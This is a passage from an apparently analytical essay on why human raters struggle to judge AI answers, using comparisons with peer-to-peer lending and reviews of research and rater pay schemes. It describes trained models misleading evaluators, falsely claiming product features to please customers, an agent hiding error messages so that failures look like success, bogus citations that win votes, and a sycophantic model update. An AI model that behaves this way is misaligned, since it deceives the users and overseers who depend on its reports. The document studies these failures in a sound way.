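Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, so the actual effects may be smaller. Employers can also use other evidence, such as reviews from past clients, but that does little to help able newcomers who have none.

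We expect loan stories to become less informative in the same way. The borrowers in *When Words Sweat* wrote their requests long before chatbots. A chatbot asked for a persuasive request might remove the pleading and the short-term words, even if no one meant to hide them. The evidence from hiring cannot establish whether loan requests have actually become less informative as a result.

### What a wrong answer costs a model

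Readers have had some reason to trust long, polished and confident writing. A person who knows nothing about kidney disease would need days of research to write three orderly pages on it, while a specialist could do it in an hour. That difference in time made length and polish reasonable signs of knowledge.

Most of this difference disappears when the sender is a language model. It has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so its only losses are the computing power an answer takes and any reward it misses in training. Three pages take more computation than one, but about the same amount whether they are right or wrong, as in the case where the reference costs everyone $300. A confident tone takes no extra computation.

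Features such as length may still carry some information about correctness. A model may both write more and be more accurate on subjects that its training data covered well. Length would then correlate with correctness for a while, much as wording correlated with repayment on Prosper. But the correlation weakens if training rewards length itself.

Claims that someone can check are different, since a wrong answer can be caught. Examples include a page number, a worked calculation and a link to a source. The cost of faking them depends on how often people check. Suppose two answers are otherwise equal, and an extra citation raises one answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%, roughly the effect found on Search Arena. Suppose also that a rater who finds the citation to be bogus picks that answer only 20% of the time. If a share p of raters check, a bogus citation breaks even when:

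57 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 50

This gives p = 7/37, or about 19%. If fewer than about one rater in five checks the citations, bogus ones gain more votes than they lose. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations did almost as well as supporting ones, so it seems unlikely that that many users were checking.

On Prosper, the auction itself penalized borrowers who set their maximum rate too low. They went without a loan even if no lender thought about what the rate meant. Faking a citation, by contrast, carries a risk only when someone opens it.

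Developers can attach a similar penalty to confident wrong answers, at least on questions whose answers they know. For example, they could give a model 1 point for a correct answer, subtract 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 when it declines to answer. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − 3(1 − q) points on average, which is above zero only when q is more than 75%. A model that learned this rule well would answer only when it was fairly likely to be right, so the fact that it answered would be evidence that the answer was correct. Nobody can penalize wrong answers to unverifiable questions, so the reader would have to hope that the model follows the same rule there.

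## How often raters are right, and what training on their ratings changes

Researchers can measure how often raters are right by testing them on questions whose answers only the researchers know. People without specialist knowledge did only slightly better than guessing on such tests. Training a model on raters' judgments can make their job harder, because the model's answers change to suit their habits.

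### Judging a model by its explanation

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. About two-thirds of the participants judged GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and the rest judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right.

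The researchers used the AUC to measure how well participants' estimates ranked correct answers above wrong ones. They also calculated it for the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants could not see this probability.

| Questions and model | AUC of participants | AUC of model's confidence | Participants' share of the model's gain over guessing |
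|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 | 35% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 | 41% |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 | 33% |

Prosper's lenders had an AUC of 0.682 and achieved 87% of the statistical model's gain. Comparing the participants with them is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the lenders' figure comes from pooled bids, while the participants' figures are averages of individual scores. The statistical model at Prosper also relied mostly on facts that lenders could see, whereas a language model's confidence may barely show in its explanation. The low shares in the table therefore reflect missing information as well as poor judgement.

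Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33% of cases and it was right in 39%.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length and tone of the explanations. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the third version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

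This result helps show whether people like length for its own sake or take it as a sign of correctness. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the probability that an answer was correct, so a liking for long answers should not have affected their estimates much. At least some people evidently take length as a sign of correctness, or respond to the extra reasons in a longer explanation.

Participants were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so on average the phrases did not indicate which answers were right. They then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that expressed its doubts accurately. In this subset, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they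 had with the models' usual explanations, although still less well than the model's confidence did. People can therefore make good use of accurate expressions of doubt. But these expressions also lower their confidence in an answer, so we expect a model trained for their approval to express less doubt.

### Lay judgements of medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 of GPT-3's highly accurate answers, 30 of its less accurate ones and 30 of the doctors' answers.

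In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people who did not know the source judged whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers, 87% of its less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. With equal numbers of accurate and less accurate AI answers, they would have judged 54% correctly, which is the average of the 95% of accurate answers they accepted and the 13% of less accurate ones they rejected. They were also about as willing to follow the less accurate advice as the accurate advice.

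Length and tone do not explain why people accepted inaccurate answers. The three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words and did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or ease of reading. These similarities also left participants with fewer cues for telling the answers apart.

The physicians' grades are an imperfect measure of the truth. Some of the less accurate answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong, since most of the physicians had marked them "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Lay participants may therefore have been right to accept some of the answers graded as less accurate. GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to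 notice. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

### How optimisation uses up a cue

A borrower on Prosper had few chances to learn what lenders liked, and anyone who tried again after a failed listing had to guess why it had failed. A model in training gets far more feedback, because it gets a score from the reward model for every answer it writes.

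Any feature that raises the score will therefore spread, and one that takes no effort to add will soon stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Raters may keep giving it the same weight. In the lens model, their consistency (R_s) then stays the same, but the cues predict the truth less well (R_e falls), so their accuracy falls.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of this kind in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the price, while the model also has information about the product. The researchers wrote three versions of 1,200 scenarios. The model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and left the question open in the third. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training that rewarded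 immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the model's information showed | Model claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so we can calculate how much a customer could learn from the model's claim that a product had the feature. Before training, the model's information supported that claim 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 73% of the time. After training, the figure was 97.8 / (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) = 39%. The information would have supported a customer who ignored the model and assumed that every product had the feature 33% of the time, so training had made the claim almost useless to customers.

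Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same products. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims. The model could still distinguish the cases fairly well, but its statements to customers no longer depended much on which case applied.

This was a small model, and a reward for immediate satisfaction is extreme, because a customer may be pleased with a false claim until the product arrives. Developers normally mix several signals. But something similar seems to have happened in ordinary use with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which drew on users' clicks. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The clicks were only part of the reward, so they may not be the only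 cause.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human judgements makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks on which they could check whether the model was right. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

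For the questions, the researchers trained the model in two separate ways. One used a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgements of earlier answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 votes by Chatbot Arena users. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

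They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators did not know which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer, while referring to the story, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before training | After training | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training |
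|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before the model was trained, evaluators misjudged about 40% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than random guessing. Unsure evaluators were counted as rejecting the answer, so cautious people were bound to make some errors. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong outputs on the same questions.

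Overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs, while correctness hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the model had improved.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so their extra errors did not come from laziness. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people either.

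Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose this time, and false approvals increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

A reward that predicts human verdicts well can still be a poor target for training. The reward for programs, based on the two easiest tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. Training on this reward made the model better at getting approval, but it did not write many more correct programs.

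### An attempt to reproduce the result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code for this experiment and identifies serious problems with the question-answering task. The human evaluators could consult the story, but the reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring. The model in training usually received only the beginning of the story. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. In most cases, therefore, the model could only guess, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones.

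They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but no longer gave both models the whole story, accuracy stayed near 50%. So a reward model trained on human preferences could teach a model to answer correctly, provided both had access to the evidence.

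Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would also have judged the more accurate model's answers better. They tested neither the task-specific reward nor the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment reveals much about how often this happens in normal training. According to them, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The original paper does not mention this choice.

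For unverifiable answers, a reward model without access to the story is a reasonable stand-in for the rater, who may be judging a paragraph about kidney disease without medical knowledge. The model being trained may have extensive knowledge of kidney disease, so there is no similar reason to hide the story from it. The most useful experiment here would give the whole story to the model being trained and withhold it from the reward model, but Chandna and colleagues always gave it to both or restricted both. The simulated shop comes closer because the model had the product information and the customer did not, and the model's claims became much less truthful in that setting.

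### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The rater sees only part of what an AI agent did, such as a log file, and judges the agent by the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. The rater's choices between two logs then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. If the developer trains the agent as though the rater had seen everything, training maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks instead of how good it is.

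The theory distinguishes two kinds of error. A rater overestimates when apparent value exceeds true value and underestimates when it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which an agent can go wrong compared with the best possible agent:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when the agent makes the rater overestimate it more, on average, and its apparent value is higher.
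- Overjustification occurs when the agent makes the rater underestimate it less, on average, but its true value is lower. It spends too much on showing that it has done well, like a student who uses the whole of a weekly meeting to prove that last week's work was sound and leaves no time to plan the next step.

They prove that an agent trained on apparent value must show at least one of these faults if it is not truly the best agent and the best agent does not maximise apparent value. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

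In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software. The first installation always works and is worth 1 point. The agent can stop there or attempt the second, which brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. It can also attempt the second with error messages switched off. If that attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the first installation. This hidden failure is worse for the user, and we can set its total at −9.

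Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees such a quiet log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. The rater then values the quiet log at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1. An agent that hides errors has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1. The table also gives a second case, in which the installation succeeds 30% of the time and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60%.

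| What the agent does after the first installation | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Attempts the second, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts the second, errors hidden | 1.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 |

In the first case, the best choice is to attempt the installation openly, but training selects the agent that hides its errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the agent by 4 points on average. In the second case, the best choice is to stop, but the rater finds a quiet log so suspicious that training selects the open attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent takes a bad risk to avoid seeming to hide something.

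### What correct beliefs would repair

The two cases show that general suspicion does not reliably solve the problem. In the first case, suspicion above 50% would have made the open attempt look best. In the second, suspicion of 60% led the agent to take a risk it should have avoided.

A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not make either mistake. If the agent always hides its errors, the rater knows that every quiet log means a hidden failure and is worth −9, so the agent's apparent value falls to its true value of 1. If the agent always stops after the first installation, the rater knows that a quiet log is harmless and worth 1. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are always equal when the rater knows the agent's exact behaviour, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, a case they call unrealistic.

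Training can also make a correct belief false. Suppose one in five quiet logs from the untrained agent hides a failure, and the rater correctly believes the chance is 20%. Training on this rater's choices favours hiding errors, and eventually every quiet log hides a failure. To stay right, the rater would have to become more suspicious as the agent changed. By then a quiet log is no longer a useful cue, for the same reason that the model's claims in the shop stopped being useful.

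Alternatively, the developer could correct for what the rater cannot see. A developer who knew what the rater believed after each log might be able to infer the rater's values from their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases based on such examples. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three, while standard training found it in none. But the rater was simulated and the researchers knew its beliefs exactly, which no developer could expect with real people.

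Even then, a developer cannot recover everything about the rater's values. When the second installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages. Suppose the rater thinks each possibility equally likely and values both at 11. Another rater with the same beliefs might value a success with error messages switched off at 21 and an ordinary success at 1. The average is still 11, so both raters would make the same choices between logs and a developer could not tell them apart, although the second would want the agent to switch off error messages and the first would not. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In some of their examples there is no ambiguity, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then lead to only small mistakes about the rater's values.

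Similarly, for ordinary answers, a rater can know how often a model is right without being able to tell which answers are right. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. A participant who knew this could have given every answer a 55% chance of being correct without being overconfident. But the participant's AUC would have been 0.5, because giving every answer the same number doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

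### What weak judges can still teach

People's ratings have nevertheless improved language models a great deal. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training aimed at preference, so this does not establish that the answers were more accurate. But OpenAI also found that models trained this way made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. The rise from 49% to 72% in the repeated experiment is also a gain in accuracy, and the reward model behind it was trained on ordinary users' votes.

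Weak judgements can be useful because training needs only a small tendency in the right direction. Suppose raters who compare a right answer with a wrong one choose the right one 59% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, being correct then raises an answer's score by ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36 points. If the other 41% of choices are random errors, they make this estimate less precise, but more data will correct for that, and correct answers will still score higher on average.

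Training can still encourage correctness when raters also favor an irrelevant feature. Suppose polish is worth 0.8 points. A polished wrong answer then beats a plain right one 61% of the time, so a single comparison between them misleads more often than not. But an answer that is both polished and right scores highest, at 1.16. If the model can produce such answers, training will encourage both qualities, and once every answer is polished, correctness is the main way left to gain points. This may be roughly what happened when the model could read the whole story.

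The outcome is worse if the model has no way to find the right answer, as with most of the shortened stories. It then can't gain points by being correct, so it can raise its score only through polish. Polish may also make mistakes harder to see. If raters choose the right answer only 51% of the time when both answers are polished, correctness adds just 0.04 points, which leaves the model little to learn from. The increase in false approvals that Wen and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

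Sometimes the model must choose between a true answer and a pleasing one. A shop assistant, for example, cannot both admit that a product lacks the feature a customer wants and please the customer by promising it. If honesty is worth 0.36 points and good news 0.8, the false promise scores higher, and better training will make the model more likely to give it. Many questions that people cannot check involve the same choice, such as whether a symptom is harmless or a business plan is sound.

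## What the judge gains or loses

Wen and colleagues' evaluators made many mistakes even though they earned more for correct judgements. Most raters have less reason to try. A lender loses money on a bad loan, but a paid rater earns the same whether the answer they chose turns out to be right or wrong, and a user who votes earns nothing.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because lenders had little at stake on any one loan. A Prosper lender could bid as little as $50. Suppose ten minutes spent on a listing raises the expected return by one percentage point a year. The borrower repays monthly, so the balance averages about $25 over three years, and the gain is 0.01 × $25 × 3 = $0.75, or $4.50 per hour of work.

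A lender gains more from a good rule for choosing loans than from reading one listing closely. A lender who bids $50 on each of a hundred loans gains $75 from the same improvement and has to work out the rule only once. This may be why people with so little money at stake in each loan still used facts like past delinquencies sensibly. A rater can also apply one rule to hundreds of comparisons, but normally earns no more from a rule that picks out correct answers than from one that picks out long answers.

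Users who vote have an interest in quality, since they asked the question and may act on the answer. But they benefit from having the better answer, whichever one they vote for.

### When the platform bears the loss

The Chinese platform Renrendai shows what lenders do when a bad loan costs them little. *User Interface and Firsthand Experience in Retail Investing* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined 10,385 loans made there between September 2012 and December 2014. Borrowers set a fixed interest rate, above a minimum that depended on their credit rating, and investors contributed until the loan was fully funded. If a borrower missed a monthly payment, Renrendai repaid the outstanding principal within 31 days, so the investor lost at most two months' interest. At 12% interest, that is 10 yuan on the median investment of 500 yuan (about $70). Without the guarantee, an investor who lost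 half the balance would have lost 250 yuan.

A quarter of the loans filled within 42 seconds, and 90% within eight minutes. Loans with higher interest rates filled faster, by an average of 89 seconds for each increase of 2.2 percentage points (one standard deviation). *Investing with Fast Thinking* (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, estimated the effect as a percentage instead. Its estimate was a 36% reduction, which would take the median loan from 80 seconds to 51. The worst credit rating, "High Risk", had no significant relation to filling time in either version.

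Yet the ratings contained useful information. Liao and colleagues estimated that High Risk loans defaulted about eight times as often as other loans at the same interest rate. But they returned only about one percentage point less a year, because Renrendai covered most of the losses. An extra percentage point of interest added 0.79 points to the return.

Ignoring the ratings was therefore sensible. The average loan returned about 11% a year, and a bank deposit about 3%. Suppose an investor who checks ratings earns 12% but, in a share m of cases, finds the loan already full and leaves the money in the bank. Checking breaks even when:

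12 × (1 − m) + 3 × m = 11

This gives m = 1/9, so an investor who missed more than one loan in nine by checking would do better not to check. The real threshold was higher, since someone who missed a loan could soon try another. But the gain from checking was only about 5 yuan a year on a typical investment.

The guarantee was probably not the only reason. Renrendai displayed the interest rate in large type and the credit rating in small type, and its mobile app left the rating out. People chose fewer High Risk loans when Liao and colleagues showed them the rating in larger, orange type. Haste also mattered. In an experiment with 72 graduate students, those who had to choose a loan within 42 seconds picked higher rates and took more risk than those who had to wait at least 180 seconds. Another study of Renrendai found that investors responded to creditworthiness to some extent, so filling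 times may not capture everything they noticed.

Prosper gave no guarantee, and its lenders' interest rates did predict default. This fits the idea that stakes matter, but Prosper's auctions also ran for days, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the guarantee.

Renrendai's investors responded strongly to the interest rate, which determined their earnings, but neglected a cue that mainly affected the platform's losses, so they were not careless in general. We expect raters also to attend to whatever affects their pay, such as speed and passing checks. They may still care about the truth for its own sake, as Duarte and colleagues' online workers perhaps did.

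### What raters are paid for

Flat pay per task rewards speed. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for about 3,250 words plus a short tutorial. Leaving the tutorial aside, someone who read every word at 250 words a minute would earn about $14 an hour, and someone who read only half of them at that speed would earn about $28.

Most public accounts of raters' working conditions come from workers and unions, so they are better evidence of what some raters face than of what is typical. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker called John says he started at $15 an hour. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting Business Insider, describes a worker whom Uber recruited for AI training at $150 an hour. It also reports that some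 contractors received no hours in a given week, and that Uber dismissed one about a week after the start without giving a reason in its email.

In April 2025, employees of GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplies raters for Google's Gemini, published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security, according to The Nation (2025). Google has up to 12,000 AI contract workers, by one estimate in the article. A Google rater at another contractor, Telus, told the American union CWA that low-paid workers were treated as little more than ID numbers. People who may lose the work at any moment have little reason to spend extra time on a hard comparison, or to admit that they cannot judge it.

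Figures for time limits are scarcer and older. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that some workers who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot had as little as three minutes per task. According to the passage OSNews quotes, the workers had no specific expertise in the subjects, which ranged from medication doses to state laws. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which covers the same investigation, reports pay as low as $14 an hour. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had three minutes per answer.

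In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting raters avoid guessing by skipping tasks outside their expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, GlobalLogic's raters had been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and ask raters to rate the parts they understand and note that they lack expertise. One contractor objected that skipping had allowed someone better qualified to do the task.

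Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. This fairly answers the charge that novices train Gemini directly. But raters who cannot judge an answer's medical content can still judge its headings and tone, so their ratings will probably depend more on those features. Unless Google sets these ratings aside, they can mislead anyone who uses the combined ratings to decide which version of a model is better.

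### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here the company, pays an agent, here the rater, for work whose quality it cannot observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the rater as choosing η, the share of comparisons to judge carefully, and picking at random on the rest. If w is the rater's pay, the two sides gain:

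- Rater: G(w) − E(η), the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort
- Company: μ(η) − w, the value of the data minus the pay

Each further increase in care takes the rater at least as much effort as the last. If w is fixed, a rater who cares only about pay and effort will choose η = 0. The company therefore has to tie pay to some evidence of care.

Agreement with an expert is one kind of evidence that a rater is careful, but careful people may reasonably prefer different answers. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would prefer the same one. A fully careful rater then agrees with an expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. A rater who is careful with four comparisons out of five and picks at random on the fifth agrees 56.4% of the time. The company would need about 10,000 expert checks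 to distinguish that rater from the fully careful one with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If 95% of each group preferred the same answer, about 190 checks would be enough.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks even an ideal test would need on four real datasets. On three of them, where many pairs were close calls, it needed about 100 to 500 checks per rater. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

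"Judging Quality That Cannot Be Checked: What Retail Lenders Suggest About Human Raters of AI Answers" proposes showing raters some comparisons twice. If a careful rater makes the same pick both times in 95% of repeats, a rater who is careful with only four comparisons out of five will do so in 86%. About 110 repeats are enough to tell the two raters apart. The test doesn't require an expert, and it works however much raters differ from each other.

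Repeated comparisons catch careless raters only if those raters pick at random, as the model assumes. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will repeat every pick and get a perfect score. In the lens model, repeated comparisons are evidence of consistency, so Anna and Ben, who were equally consistent, would both pass.

The company can base pay on the evidence by offering a fixed bonus for passing a test, or by letting pay rise in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much the company loses under each scheme compared with observing η directly. As the number of checks n grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size with the bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay. More checks make the bonus test more precise,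 but they also let raters work closer to the pass mark and still expect to pass.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed into a rater's ordinary work. Because the rater does not know which tasks are gold questions, a bonus for answering those correctly can encourage care on every task. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements from a similar principal–agent model. The answer must be certain, or a response marked wrong might be a legitimate difference of opinion. The question must also look like the other tasks, or raters will save their effort for it.

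They tested this with 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were gold questions, and raters who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment. The gold questions looked like the rest for half of the raters, while for the other half they contained an explicit instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions, raters who passed | Accuracy on other questions, raters who failed | Difference |
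|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from weaker ones somewhat better. The experiment does not show that these questions made anyone work harder, because every rater was offered the same bonus. The seven other questions also had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the results about comparisons that raters cannot check.

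An unverifiable question poses two problems for this method. If nobody knows the answer, the question cannot be gold, and a rater who realises this can safely guess. If a specialist does know the answer, the company can use it as a gold question, but a bonus encourages effort only where effort helps:

bonus × share of gold questions × gain in the chance of being right > cost of the effort

Suppose a rater values their time at $15 an hour, so five minutes of checking costs $1.25, and one question in ten is gold. If checking raises the chance of being right from 50% to 95%, as it might when the rater is checking a date, the bonus per correct gold question must exceed about $28 to make checking worthwhile. If checking raises the chance only from 50% to 55%, as it might when a lay reader is checking a paragraph on kidney disease, the bonus must exceed $250.

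The way a company finds gold questions can also preserve earlier raters' mistakes. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain, perhaps with experts to filter them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. But the reward model learned from preferences. If earlier raters favoured polished wrong answers, some gold questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the bonus will then go to raters who also favour such answers. Expert filtering would catch this only where the experts check the content.

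### Why pay for accuracy fails as AI improves

Many raters now start from an AI model's suggestion and correct it where necessary. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this undermines pay for accuracy. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a rater who makes effort e catches its errors with probability q(e), the final answer is correct with probability:

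1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Effort therefore improves the result only when the AI has made a mistake. Suppose again that checking costs the rater $1.25 and catches every error. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a company that pays R for each correct result adds p × R to the expected pay of a rater who checks. To cover the cost of checking, R must be at least $6.25 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and at least $125 if it is wrong 1% of the time. In the second case, the company pays at least $125 for almost every item to correct one in a hundred.

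Yin and colleagues prove that when raters are neutral about risk and pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated rules, including gold questions and pay for agreement, may slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero, which they call incentive collapse.

Their remedy is to plant errors. In a small share of tasks, the company deliberately shows the rater a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus for correcting it. In their simplest example, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of catching an error, and its cost is e²/2. The rater's best effort is then:

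e = share of planted errors × value of the bonus

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this formula. If one task in ten contains a planted error and the bonus is worth 5 units, the rater makes an effort of 0.5 and catches half of all errors, however rare the AI's own errors are.

Planted errors must resemble the AI's real mistakes, or raters will learn to look only for the planted kind. Yin and colleagues propose either altering a suggestion or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Both require someone to know the right answer. A company could change a dose in a medical answer that doctors had confirmed, but it couldn't do the same with a forecast about the next decade.

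### Pay for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can pay raters for agreeing with each other. But a shared habit can produce more agreement than careful work. Suppose two raters both choose the longer answer, with occasional slips, and agree 90% of the time. Two others check the answers independently, and each is right 70% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

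The table shows what a rater expects to earn at $1 per match, if length has no relation to correctness.

| Rater's method | Other rater chooses the longer answer | Other rater checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the longer answer | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| Checks | $0.50 | $0.58 |

A rater who expects everyone else to go by length loses 40 cents by checking. If everyone else checks, the rater earns 8 cents more by checking than by going by length. That gain would cover the $1.25 worth of effort only if the company paid more than $15 per match.

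Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that try to correct this. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare the main types. Some pay more for agreeing on a rare report than on a common one. Others subtract the amount of agreement that the two raters' habits would produce on unrelated items:

pay = 1 if the reports match, otherwise 0, minus the expected rate of chance matches

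Subtracting the agreement rate on unrelated pairs removes the reward for always picking the answer on the left. Two raters who do this match every time, but they would also match on unrelated pairs, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters can still earn more by relying on a shared cue, such as length, than by checking the answers. If the longer answer is on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who go by length earn 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, while those who check earn 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08.

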